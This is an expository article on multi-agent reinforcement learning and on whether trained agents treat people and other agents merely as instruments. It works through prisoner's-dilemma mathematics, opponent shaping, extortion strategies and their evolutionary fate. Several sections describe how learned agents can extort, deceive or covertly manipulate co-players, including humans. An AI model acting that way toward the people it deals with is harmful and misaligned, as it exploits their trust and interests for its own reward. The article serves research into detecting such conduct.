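# Multi-agent reinforcement learning and the selection of agents that treat humans and other agents as instruments

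## Training several agents at once, and what it means to treat another as an instrument

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers have used it to build systems that play StarCraft II, poker and Diplomacy (a board game in which players negotiate alliances and can betray one another), and more recently to train language models that negotiate with one another. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, each program's score depends on what the others do, and the others are learning too. A program rewarded only for its own score can therefore gain by acting better itself or by getting the others to act differently. It might influence them through reciprocity and stable cooperation, or through threats, bluffs and exploitation, and the other party may be a person. If such a program does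 end up cooperating, the question remains whether it gives the other's interests any weight or cooperates only while that raises its own score.

### One learner

Murphy's survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes a simple loop. At each step an agent observes something of its environment, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule by which it picks actions from what it has observed is its policy, and in modern systems the policy is usually a neural network. Designers decide what earns reward: a point for a won game, say, or the profit on a sale. The agent's objective is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones discounted:

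$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the agent is myopic and only the next reward counts. One can also read γ as the probability that the interaction continues for another step. This reading is important in repeated games because an agent that will probably meet the same party again has future rewards to lose.

Training starts with a policy that acts more or less at random or, for a language model, one already trained on text. The agent plays many episodes, and a typical algorithm compares the return that followed each action with the return the agent usually gets from that point. It then makes the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely. The update doesn't depend on why an action raised the return, so a bluff that raised it becomes more likely, just as a sound chess move would.

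### Several learners

The standard model for several learners is the Markov game. In each state of the world every agent chooses an action at the same moment. The actions together determine the probabilities of the next state, and each agent receives a reward from its own reward function. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, write the objective of agent *j*, given the policies Π of everyone in the game, as

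$$J^j(\Pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r^j(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big]$$

This is agent *j*'s expected return, where *s* is the state and the bold **a** stands for the actions of all the agents. So agent 1's objective depends on the actions of its co-player (any other party in the interaction, whether an AI agent or a person), but does not include the co-player's rewards. A designer can add them, as Piche and colleagues do in a variant where each agent's reward is the sum of all the agents' rewards. Otherwise, a co-player enters the calculation only as a source of useful or harmful actions.

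How much this matters depends on the game. In a zero-sum game such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. In a shared-reward game, all agents receive the same reward, so an agent that pursues its own return also pursues its co-players'. Mixed-motive games fall in between. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a software platform for studying them, treats the balance between cooperation and competition as a continuous variable, and lists supply chains, joint ventures, licensing deals and open-source coalitions as real examples. It also notes that the field's benchmarks have mostly been either fully cooperative or fully competitive, with mixed motives covered less systematically.

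Much of the field's success came from self-play, in which an agent trains with copies or earlier versions of itself. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go this way. For zero-sum games in which both sides see the whole board, theory guarantees that self-play settles on policies neither side can improve. The guarantee doesn't extend to other games. *Reinforcement Learning* explains that policies there may cycle, as beginners' choices do in rock-paper-scissors, and the result can be easy to exploit. Piche and colleagues guard against this by keeping earlier versions of the agent and drawing the co-player from them in a fraction of the games. Self-play doesn't by itself make an agent considerate of its co-player, because when each copy has its own reward, each copy's update still uses only its own return.

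### The prisoner's dilemma in numbers

The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest game that shows the problem with mixed motives. Its name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells, each of whom can stay silent or implicate the other. In the game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the agent's points first and the co-player's second.

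| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the policy that gives an agent the highest reward against a given co-player's policy. Here an agent gets 4 rather than 3 by defecting against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 by defecting against a defector, so defection is the best response to anything the co-player might do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. When played once, this game has only one equilibrium, mutual defection, which gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 3. The game is therefore a social dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does.

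With these payoffs the arithmetic is unusually clean. Whatever the co-player does, an agent that cooperates instead of defecting gives up 1 point and hands the co-player 3. If the agent cooperates with probability *p* and the co-player with probability *q*, the agent's expected score is

$$V^1 = 1 + 3q - p$$

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "naive learner" for an agent that improves its own score while treating its co-players as a fixed part of the environment. At each update, it moves its own parameters in the direction that would raise its return if the co-player's parameters stayed at their present values. In the one-round game, the learner controls only the −*p* term of the formula, so every update lowers *p*, whatever *q* is. Two naive learners therefore end up at mutual defection and stay there.

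The larger term, though, is 3*q*, because the co-player's cooperation is worth three times what the agent saves by defecting. In a single round, the agent cannot affect *q*. But if the game repeats and the co-player remembers earlier rounds, or if the co-player is itself learning, *q* depends on what the agent does, and an agent that pursues only its own points has a reason to try to raise it. It can reciprocate, cooperating only as long as the co-player does. Or it can try to change what the co-player learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. Foerster and colleagues designed their method for opponent shaping and describe the resulting agents as ones that "learn to cooperate out of self-interest".

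### A test for instrumental treatment

Moral philosophers have long asked what it means to treat another person as an instrument. Immanuel Kant's rule of 1785 forbids treating a person "merely as a means", but philosophers have had great difficulty saying when someone breaks it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* stresses that using people is often harmless. Customers use waiters to get food, for example, and waiters use customers to get tips. Handling someone roughly is also not always a way of using them. On one account in the entry, an usher who shoves a spectator aside to reach a child slipping through a balcony railing has not used the spectator, because the spectator's presence does not help her reach the child.

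Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, turned Kant's rule into something a computer can check. Their model lists the available actions, their consequences, the causal links between them, the people involved, which events affect whom for better or worse, and the goals of each action. On the reading they consider closest to ordinary speech, an action treats a person as a means if something it brings about affects her and helps cause the goal. It treats her as an end if some goal affects her for the better and none for the worse. The rule requires that anyone treated as a means also be treated as an end.

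In their best example, Bob gives Alice flowers only because seeing Alice thrilled will make Celia happy. The rule forbids this. If Alice's happiness is also one of his goals, the rule permits it, even though the act and all its effects are the same. Lindner and Bentzen point out that utilitarian reasoning would allow both versions.

The example isolates what matters, but it also shows why the formalism will not transfer directly to trained agents. The formalism needs a list of the agent's goals, which the modeller writes for Bob but nobody writes for a neural network. A designer writes a reward, training produces a policy, and the policy's goals remain a matter of interpretation. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), a later attempt at the same project, raises a different objection, that Lindner and Bentzen rely on an informal and subjective notion of what "affects" a person. This objection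 loses most of its force in a game with stated payoffs, because the payoffs determine who gains and who loses. The missing list of goals is the harder problem, and solving it requires something observable to use in place of the list.

Instrumental treatment is behaviour towards a co-player that depends only on what the co-player's responses bring the agent. Three conditions make the definition testable.

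1. **The co-player's payoff has no weight in the agent's objective.** Reading the training reward is a start, but the learned policy may not match it. A better check is to change what the co-player receives while holding its behaviour fixed. Take a scripted co-player that always cooperates, and let the experimenter announce that it will now lose 50 points, where before it got 0, whenever the agent defects. An agent that gives its payoff no weight plays on exactly as before.
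2. **The agent gains through the co-player's responses.** Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe a way of drawing this. One maps the causal paths from an agent's actions to its reward, and if a path runs through another party's behaviour, the agent has an incentive to control that behaviour. They add that the incentive does not show that the agent acts on it.
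3. **The agent's conduct changes once the co-player can no longer reward or punish it.** An announced last round does this, and so does anonymity. Carroll and colleagues suggest something similar for detecting intent: alter how a system's actions influence the world, and see whether it adapts so as to keep its influence.

All three conditions have to hold, because none is enough by itself. An agent that ignores everyone meets the first, and two friends who trade with each other meet the second. The third is also ambiguous alone, because an agent might stop cooperating in the last round only to protect itself from a co-player it expects to defect.

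The three conditions also require less than Kant's rule, because they leave out consent and concern only whether the other's interests count. Kleingeld (2020), in *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'*, argues that the rule constrains an agent's reasoning: one must, as a matter of principle, make one's use of others conditional on their genuine consent. She imagines a genocidal dictator who selects victims for dangerous medical experiments, one of whom happens to agree. His agreement makes no difference to the dictator, so it would be odd to say that she uses everyone except him merely as a means. The three conditions do share with Kleingeld's account the idea that a good outcome for the co-player doesn't show whether the agent treated it as a mere instrument. What matters is whether the agent would have acted differently if the outcome for the co-player had been bad.

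### Defection, extortion, deception and manipulation

The simplest way to treat a co-player badly is to defect, which need not involve using it as an instrument. A naive learner in the one-round game defects whatever the co-player does, and the point it saves does not depend on the co-player's response. Kleingeld similarly observes that someone who lets another person drown has done wrong but has not *used* that person. Defection becomes exploitation when the agent gains at a co-player's expense and leaves the co-player with less than mutual cooperation would give, as in the 4–0 outcome. It becomes instrumental when the agent first acts to bring about the cooperation it then exploits.

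Extortion is a repeated-game strategy that makes cooperation the co-player's best reply while taking the larger share of the gains. It works entirely through the co-player's response and needs no secrecy, since a co-player who understands the scheme perfectly still does best by giving in. This makes it similar to what Carroll and colleagues call coercion, which leaves the victim able to decide but with only one acceptable option.

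*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) defines deception by its effects, on the model of signals between animals. One party sends a signal, and the other forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if the action brings the sender an actual or potential gain, the action is reasonable given the belief, and the belief conflicts with what the sender believes. The prisoner's dilemma shows why the second condition matters. Suppose the agent announces "I will cooperate" and then defects. In a single round, the announcement cannot deceive a co-player that counts only its own points, because defecting gives that co-player more points whatever it believes. In a repeated game, the same announcement can make cooperating look like the start of a long and beneficial arrangement. If the co-player then cooperates, the agent gets 4 points by defecting.

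Chen and colleagues chose this definition to avoid having to prove intent. A definition based on false statements alone would miss misleading silence and would count the ordinary errors of language models as deception. To tell a deceptive pattern from a lucky error, they check whether the signal becomes more frequent as it becomes more useful to the sender, recurs in similar situations, and demonstrably changes what the receiver does. The definition still relies on some mental vocabulary, since its third clause requires someone to say what a network believes. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), a paper on detecting deception in games, sets a stricter standard, under which a deceptive policy *knowingly* installs a false belief. In one of its cases, a buyer hides which item she prefers so that the seller will offer it more cheaply.

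Manipulation is the broadest of these terms and the least settled. Carroll and colleagues find four elements in existing definitions: an incentive to influence someone, intent, covertness and harm. They regard covertness as probably essential, since influence that a person knows about is persuasion if she agrees to it and coercion if she does not. Deception is a special case of manipulation, which can also use true statements. Their example is a speaker who tells someone about recent, real plane crashes to keep them from boarding a plane.

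Ward (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, takes a different approach that suits games better. An agent has a manipulation incentive if it would influence a target's action in a way that leaves the target worse off, and a cooperation incentive if the influence leaves the target better off. In his example, two people disagree about which vaccines to make, and each has an AI assistant that learns their preferences by watching them. One assistant can gain by poisoning the other person, which prevents that person's assistant from learning what they wanted.

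Ward's version is easy to compute, but "worse off" needs a baseline. A co-player that gives in to extortion gets between 1 and 3 points a round, which is more than it would get from mutual defection and less than from mutual cooperation, so extortion harms or benefits it depending on the comparison. The definition of exploitation uses mutual cooperation as the baseline, and by that standard extortion is harmful. Manipulation differs from extortion in being covert, and deception is manipulation that involves a false belief.

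### Identical records

Suppose two agents each play a long repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. The first agent counts only its own points, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. Steady cooperation earns it 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30, steady defection earns 4 + 9 = 13, and defecting once before returning to cooperation earns 28.3, so it cooperates in every round. The second agent counts its own points plus half of the co-player's. Cooperating means giving up 1 point to give the co-player 3, which the agent values at 1.5, so it also cooperates in every round and its record is identical to the first agent's.

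The two agents behave differently when told that the next round is the last. The first defects, because it gets 4 instead of 3. The second keeps cooperating, because 3 + 1.5 is more than 4 + 0. But it would also keep cooperating with a co-player that always defects, since 0 + 2 is more than 1 + 0.5, and it would be exploited for as long as the game lasted. A sensible designer would want an agent with some regard for others to protect itself too, and such an agent may defect in the last round for defensive reasons. A cleaner test is to pair the agent with a co-player that it knows will always cooperate. The agent then has no defensive reason to defect, so defecting to get the 4 can only be exploitation.

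Even on that test, an agent may cooperate without real regard for its co-player. A network trained only on games without a visible end may cooperate in an announced last round because the announcement means nothing to it, or may cooperate with a pushover out of habit. Training it further under the new conditions would show what behavior the reward supports, but not why the original policy cooperated, because a reward for the agent's own score would wear away real regard as readily as habit. During the original training, an agent with real regard and one without it both earned 3 points a round as long as the game stayed long and the co-player kept reciprocating. Because the update depends only on the return, it did not favor either agent.

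## Mathematical results on defection, extortion and generosity

### Why naive learners defect

For one round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, the expected scores of the agent and its co-player are

$$V^1 = 1 + 3q - p, \qquad V^2 = 1 + 3p - q$$

with *p* and *q* again as the agent's and the co-player's probabilities of cooperating. Differentiating the agent's score gives

$$\frac{\partial V^1}{\partial p} = -1, \qquad \frac{\partial V^1}{\partial q} = 3$$

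A naive learner follows only the first of these. Foerster and colleagues write its update as a step of size δ in the direction $\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1$, where θ¹ denotes the agent's parameters. In a network, *p* usually depends on the parameters through an S-shaped curve, and the slope becomes −*p*(1 − *p*). This slope approaches zero near full cooperation and full defection but never turns positive, so the learner keeps moving toward full defection, though more slowly as it gets close.

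These derivatives are constants because 3 + 1 = 4 + 0, which makes the effects of the two players' choices add up. Game theorists call this case a donation game, in which each player can give up *c* points, here 1, to give the other *b* points, here 3. Much of the literature uses the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 instead. Defecting then gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, and the learner moves in the same direction as in the donation game.

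Repeating the game helps naive learners only under a condition. Let each player respond to the other's last move, cooperating with probability *a* after cooperation and *d* after defection, and call the difference *r* = *a* − *d* the player's responsiveness. Over many rounds, if the agent cooperates slightly more often, the co-player's rate of cooperation rises by *r*₂ times as much, where *r*₂ is the co-player's responsiveness. Each unit of extra cooperation therefore changes the agent's score by

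$$3r_2 - 1$$

Cooperation yields more than defection if the co-player's responsiveness exceeds one third. Tit-for-tat has a responsiveness of 1, so a naive learner that faces it learns to cooperate. Untrained learners are seldom responsive enough. If *a* and *d* are random numbers between 0 and 1, *a* − *d* exceeds one third with a probability of only 2/9. A learner that faces an unresponsive co-player lowers both of its own probabilities of cooperating. As they approach zero, so does its responsiveness, and the co-player then has no reason to cooperate either. This fits the observation by Foerster and colleagues that randomly initialised naive learners usually end up defecting even when the game has no fixed end.

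### Anticipating the co-player's next update

The method of Foerster and colleagues, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness or LOLA, brings the neglected derivative back in. A LOLA agent evaluates its score at the policy the co-player will have after its next naive update. That update is a step of size η:

$$\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

For a small step, the agent's anticipated score is approximately

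$$V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2) \approx V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2) + (\Delta\theta^2)^{T}\, \nabla_{\theta^2} V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

Foerster and colleagues differentiate this with respect to θ¹. In the second term they count only the influence of θ¹ on the co-player's step Δθ². The agent's own update is then

$$\delta\, \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 \; + \; \delta\eta\, \big(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1\big)^{T}\, \nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$$

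The first term is the naive update. The anticipation term multiplies two quantities: how much the agent gains when the co-player's policy shifts, and how much the agent's policy changes the direction in which the co-player learns.

In a single round, the first of these quantities is 3 and the second is zero. The co-player's slope is −1 whatever the agent does, so the agent cannot influence it and the anticipation term vanishes. The second quantity is exactly zero because of the donation game's payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the mixed derivative is −1, and anticipation would make the agent defect sooner. But in every one-round prisoner's dilemma, the co-player gains by defecting at any value of *p*, so the agent could at most change how fast the co-player learns to defect.

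Repetition changes this if the agent's policy depends on what happened before. Take the simplest case, a co-player that cooperates with the same probability *q* in every round and adjusts *q* by naive learning. The agent again cooperates with probability *a* after cooperation and *d* after defection. The co-player's average score is

$$V^2 = 1 + 3d + \big(3(a-d) - 1\big)\,q$$

and its slope, 3(*a* − *d*) − 1, now depends on the agent's policy. Working through the LOLA formula gives the agent's two updates:

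$$\Delta a = \delta\big[-q + 3\eta(3 - a + d)\big], \qquad \Delta d = \delta\big[-(1-q) - 3\eta(3 - a + d)\big]$$

Without the terms in η, both *a* and *d* fall. Anticipation raises *a* and lowers *d*, which moves the agent towards tit-for-tat. If all three probabilities start at 0.5, *a* rises once η exceeds about 0.056. The agent learns to reward cooperation and punish defection even though its objective includes only its own points.

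However, the agent has no reason to reward cooperation fully. The co-player learns to cooperate once *a* − *d* exceeds one third, and anything the agent gives beyond that lowers its own score. An agent that looked many steps ahead could therefore keep *a* well below 1 and still end up with a cooperative co-player. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) found that LOLA agents with a long look-ahead learn to extort naive learners.

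### Tying two scores together

Before LOLA, Press and Dyson (2012) worked out the mathematics of such strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. They considered strategies that depend only on the last round. Each consists of four probabilities of cooperating: after mutual cooperation ($p_{cc}$), after cooperating while the co-player defected ($p_{cd}$), after defecting while the co-player cooperated ($p_{dc}$), and after mutual defection ($p_{dd}$).

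Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give an elementary proof of the main result. It follows the agent's probability of cooperating from one round to the next. If the agent has just cooperated, that probability goes from 1 to $p_{cc}$ or $p_{cd}$. If it has just defected, the probability goes from 0 to $p_{dc}$ or $p_{dd}$. Adding up the expected changes over *N* rounds, everything in between cancels, which leaves only the difference between the end and the start. That difference is at most 1, so divided by *N* it tends to zero. With *v* for the long-run share of rounds that have each outcome, it follows that

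$$v_{cc}(p_{cc}-1) + v_{cd}(p_{cd}-1) + v_{dc}\,p_{dc} + v_{dd}\,p_{dd} = 0$$

The co-player influences the four shares, but the equation holds whatever it does, and the agent alone chooses the numbers that multiply the shares. Suppose it sets each of them to the same linear combination of the points that the two players receive in that outcome, α times its own plus β times the co-player's plus a constant γ. The equation then turns into a relation between the long-run average scores *s*₁ and *s*₂:

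$$\alpha s_1 + \beta s_2 + \gamma = 0$$

One player alone can impose this relation. Press and Dyson call the strategies that do so "zero-determinant" because their derivation writes the scores as determinants of a matrix, and the agent's choice of strategy makes one of the determinants zero. They also prove that the co-player cannot escape the relation by remembering more rounds. An agent that remembers one round gets the same score against a long-memory co-player as it would against some co-player that also remembers only one round.

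With α = 0, the agent can fix the co-player's score at any value from 1 to 3. For example, an agent that cooperates with probability 2/3 after the co-player cooperates and 1/3 after it defects gives every co-player an average of 2 points a round. The two probabilities differ by one third, which makes the co-player's slope zero, so the co-player gains nothing by changing its behaviour. The agent cannot fix its own score in the same way, because the only strategy that satisfies the required equations repeats the agent's first move forever.

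### An extortioner with factor 3

Press and Dyson measure each player's surplus over mutual defection, which in this game means its average score minus 1. A strategy extorts if it keeps the agent's surplus at a fixed multiple χ of the co-player's, with χ greater than 1:

$$s_1 - 1 = \chi\,(s_2 - 1)$$

To impose this, the agent calculates its own surplus minus χ times the co-player's surplus for each outcome, then divides the results by a number large enough to give valid probabilities. Its probability of cooperating next is 1 plus the scaled result if it cooperated in the last round, and the scaled result alone if it defected. The table uses χ = 3 and a divisor of 20.

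| Last round | Points (agent, co-player) | Agent's surplus − 3 × co-player's surplus | Divided by 20 | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 2 − 6 = −4 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Only the agent cooperated | 0, 4 | −1 − 9 = −10 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the co-player cooperated | 4, 0 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any divisor of 10 or more gives the same split of the surplus, and a larger one only makes the agent change its behaviour less often. Dividing by 10 gives an especially simple rule: cooperate with probability 0.6 if the other player cooperated in the last round, and never if they defected.

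Against a co-player that always cooperates, only the first and third rows occur. If *x* is the agent's long-run rate of cooperation, then *x* = 0.8*x* + 0.3(1 − *x*), so *x* = 0.6. The agent gets 3 points in 60% of rounds and 4 in the rest, an average of 3.4. The co-player gets 3 in 60% of rounds and 0 in the rest, an average of 1.8. Their surpluses are 2.4 and 0.8.

The co-player can't do better by resisting. Putting the formulas for the two scores into the extortion condition reduces it to *p* = 0.6*q*, which means that the agent cooperates 60% as often as the co-player, whatever pattern the co-player follows. The scores are then

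$$s_1 = 1 + 2.4q, \qquad s_2 = 1 + 0.8q$$

A co-player that always defects gets 1, one that cooperates half the time gets 1.4, and one that always cooperates gets the maximum of 1.8. Whatever the co-player gains by cooperating, the extortioner gains three times as much. Raising the factor χ increases the extortioner's best score, but with diminishing returns. As χ grows without limit, that score approaches 3.67, the co-player's approaches 1, and the co-player's incentive to cooperate disappears.

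Press and Dyson also simulated a co-player that learns by small steps, each raising its own score. They used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an extortion factor of 5, and varied how easily the co-player could change each part of its policy. In every run, the co-player ended up giving the extortioner the highest score the factor allowed. They did not prove that this always happens, but they reported no exception among many more runs. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, later trained an agent that learned extortion on its own when playing naive learners.

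If the extortioner can still change, a co-player that understands its situation can also refuse to cooperate until it is offered better terms, though this lowers both players' payoffs in the meantime. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. *Outlearning extortioners*, a later paper, studies "unbending" strategies for holding out in this way. If the extortioner's policy is fixed, as in Press and Dyson's example of a player who starts her extortionate strategy and then goes to lunch, refusing cannot win better terms.

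Extortion also shows that knowing what a co-player gains is different from caring about it. The designer of an extortionate strategy needs the co-player's exact payoffs to calculate the four probabilities. The strategy then responds only to moves, and its probabilities would stay the same if the co-player's losses grew.

The strategy does badly against another extortioner. If both players use factor 3, then *p* = 0.6*q* and *q* = 0.6*p*, so both must be zero. Under the rules in the table, neither player ever cooperates again after mutual defection. Two such players that begin with mutual cooperation reach that point after about six rounds on average, after which each gets 1 point a round.

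Extortion isn't a best response to the cooperation it produces, either. Against a co-player that always cooperates, the extortioner earns 3.4 points, while an agent that always defected would earn 4. An extortioner that kept learning naively after it had succeeded would therefore drift towards always defecting, and a co-player that was still learning would then stop cooperating. To keep its gains, the extortioner must stop changing its policy.

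### When extortion spreads

How often extortioners meet each other depends on how successful they are. Evolutionary game theory studies this with populations in which strategies that score well become more common, because they reproduce or because others copy them. The standard equation for the share $\pi_i$ of strategy *i* is

$$\dot{\pi}_i = \pi_i\,(w_i - \bar{w})$$

where $w_i$ is the strategy's average score against the whole population and $\bar{w}$ is the average over all strategies. Self-play has a similar feature, since a policy that succeeds there soon faces copies of itself.

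In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) used this equation to pit a zero-determinant strategy that fixes its co-player's score at 2 against "Pavlov", which repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the zero-determinant strategy beats Pavlov in every match, by about 2.45 to 2. But it scores only 2 against itself, while Pavlov scores 3 against itself, so Pavlov has the higher average in any mixture of the two. Pavlov took over even when it started as a tenth of the population. It also took over in a simulation with 1,024 individual players. When Adami and Hintze let the four probabilities mutate, populations that started with the zero-determinant strategy evolved a forgiving one, which cooperated 42% of the time even after mutual defection.

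Extortioners can invade a population of unconditional cooperators. A rare extortioner with factor 3 gets 3.4 while the cooperators get 3. As extortioners become more common, they meet each other more often and get only 1 in those matches. By the formula of Hilbe and colleagues, the two types balance at one third extortioners and two thirds cooperators, with everyone averaging 2.6. That mixture isn't stable, because a player that always defects would average 3 in it. Hilbe and colleagues compared extortion with four well-known strategies, including tit-for-tat and Pavlov, and found no equilibrium in which extortioners survive.

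Hilbe and colleagues found two situations that favour extortion. The first is a very small population, where success depends on a player's score relative to a few rivals, so lowering a rival's score helps as much as raising one's own. With their settings, this advantage disappeared once the population had more than about 10 members. The second is a contest between two separate populations, in which extortioners never meet their own kind. They modelled this with hosts and the microbes that live inside them. When both evolved at the same speed, neither side could extort the other. When the microbes evolved faster, they adapted to their hosts and made short-term gains, but the slower hosts eventually settled on extortion and took more than 90% of the surplus. By analogy, an AI agent with a frozen policy is in the hosts' position when it deals with people or programs that keep adjusting to it.

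Extortion can also lead to cooperation. In a population of defectors, an extortioner gets 1 point like everyone else, so extortioners can spread by chance. Once they have replaced many of the defectors, cooperating becomes advantageous again, and in large populations Pavlov then replaces the extortioners. Hilbe and colleagues therefore describe extortion as a catalyst. In these models, any player can meet any other. In *Evolution of extortion in structured populations*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) placed cooperators, defectors and extortioners in spatially structured populations and described extortion as a "Trojan horse".

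An extortionate strategy could survive if its players could recognize each other. Adami and Hintze considered a zero-determinant strategy that cooperates with players that carry the same tag and uses its usual tactics against everyone else. Against defectors, this strategy takes over once it exceeds 20% of the population. Adami and Hintze expect the advantage to be short-lived, because other players can evolve to copy the tag.

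### Why generosity replaces extortion

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found the most successful zero-determinant strategies by moving the reference point from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. A generous strategy accepts the larger share of any shortfall from the 3 points that mutual cooperation would pay:

$$3 - s_1 = k\,(3 - s_2), \qquad k > 1$$

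(Stewart and Plotkin use the inverse of *k*.) With *k* = 3, the condition reduces to *p* = 0.4 + 0.6*q*. The simplest version always cooperates after cooperation and forgives a defection 40% of the time. The table compares it with the extortioner of factor 3, listing the row strategy's score first.

| | Against a full cooperator | Against a full defector | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
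|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner, factor 3** | 3.4, 1.8 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2.5, 1.5 |
| **Generous player, factor 3** | 3, 3 | 0.6, 2.2 | 1.5, 2.5 | 3, 3 |

An extortioner beats a generous player by 2.5 to 1.5 in a direct match, but the generous player does better in a large population. Extortioners get 1 from each other, while a single generous player among them gets 1.5, so they will copy it. Generous players get 3 from each other, while a single extortioner among them gets 2.5, so it disappears. In a population of two, only the direct match counts, so the extortioner scores higher.

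How generous a strategy can afford to be depends on the size of the population. Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy robust if selection never favours its replacement by a newcomer, which means that a single newcomer in a population of *N* takes over with a probability of at most 1/*N*, the same as by pure chance. Under weak selection, a generous zero-determinant strategy is robust against every possible strategy, including those with long memories, exactly when

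$$1 < k \le \frac{2N-1}{N+1}$$

For large populations the limit is 2, so the generous player in the table is too forgiving. A population of such players is vulnerable to a newcomer that cooperates with its own kind and exploits the residents. The newcomer would get only 2.2 from each resident at first, but if it became common by luck, it would get 3 from its own kind and leave the residents with 0.6 in every match against it. At *k* = 2, the simplest generous strategy forgives about 29% of defections, and such a newcomer no longer has an overall advantage.

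Stewart and Plotkin then simulated evolution with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, which is the game used here with 1 point subtracted from every payoff. Populations of 100 that started with extortion and could adopt any zero-determinant strategy evolved to generosity. When mutants could have any four probabilities, larger populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance. Very small populations spent much of their time near extortion and almost none near generosity.

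Hilbe and colleagues concluded that selection in large populations does not favour zero-determinant strategies as a class, and that Pavlov-like strategies do best. Stewart and Plotkin confirmed that the class as a whole does poorly and that Pavlov does well, but found that a small generous subset of the class can match or replace Pavlov. They disagree only about which cooperative strategy does best, and the answer varies with population size and mutation rate. Neither group found that extortion persists in a large, well-mixed population.

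In the simulation, strategies spread only according to their own average score, and the co-player's points have no value of their own. The generous player looks considerate because it tolerates defections and never outscores anyone, but it succeeds entirely because of its own score. It also gives its co-player the same incentive to cooperate as the extortioner does. A co-player that cooperates with probability *q* gets 2.2 + 0.8*q* from the generous player and 1 + 0.8*q* from the extortioner, so moving from full defection to full cooperation earns it 0.8 more in both cases. The generous player differs only in giving the co-player 1.2 more points, however often the co-player cooperates.

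### Learning when agents can leave

All the strategies described so far influence a co-player by changing how they treat it, but an agent can also leave. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) proved in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* that a rule about who stays with whom can change the direction of ordinary policy-gradient learning, the method used to train most modern agents. Each agent in their model has one number, its probability *x* of cooperating, and cannot respond to what a co-player did. An agent plays an episode of *H* rounds, and after each round a fixed rule determines whether it keeps its co-player or draws a new one at random. At the end of the episode, the agent updates *x* using only its own rewards.

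On average, *x* changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2\alpha x^2(1-x)^2\,\Delta G$$

where α is the learning rate and Δ*G* is the advantage of cooperating over defecting, added up over the episode. If pairs always stay together or always split up, cooperating has no effect on whom the agent meets next. Δ*G* is then negative, and Russell and colleagues prove that the whole population converges to defection.

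The rule "out-for-tat" keeps a pair together only if both cooperated. In an episode of two rounds, cooperating in the first round costs *c*, but it gives the agent a chance to keep a cooperative co-player. If co-players' probabilities of cooperating have mean μ and variance Var, the next co-player cooperates with probability μ + Var on average after the agent cooperates, and with probability μ after it defects. Cooperating in the second round costs *c* again and brings nothing, because the episode is over. The total is

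$$\Delta G = b\,\mathrm{Var} - 2c$$

Cooperation cannot get started without variance in the population, because if all co-players are alike, keeping one is no better than drawing another. The opposite rule, which keeps a pair together only if both defected, gives the same result for two rounds, because a player can leave a bad co-player by cooperating.

With the payoffs used here, which correspond to *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, two rounds are never enough. The variance of a probability cannot exceed 1/4, so *b* Var is at most 0.75, below the required 2. By this formula, *b* must be more than eight times *c*, whereas Russell and colleagues state a weaker necessary condition of four times. Longer episodes relax the requirement, because a good co-player is worth more the longer the agent can keep it. For a population split evenly between near-certain cooperators and near-certain defectors, their equations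 first give a positive Δ*G* at four rounds, and only for agents that already cooperate about nine times out of ten.

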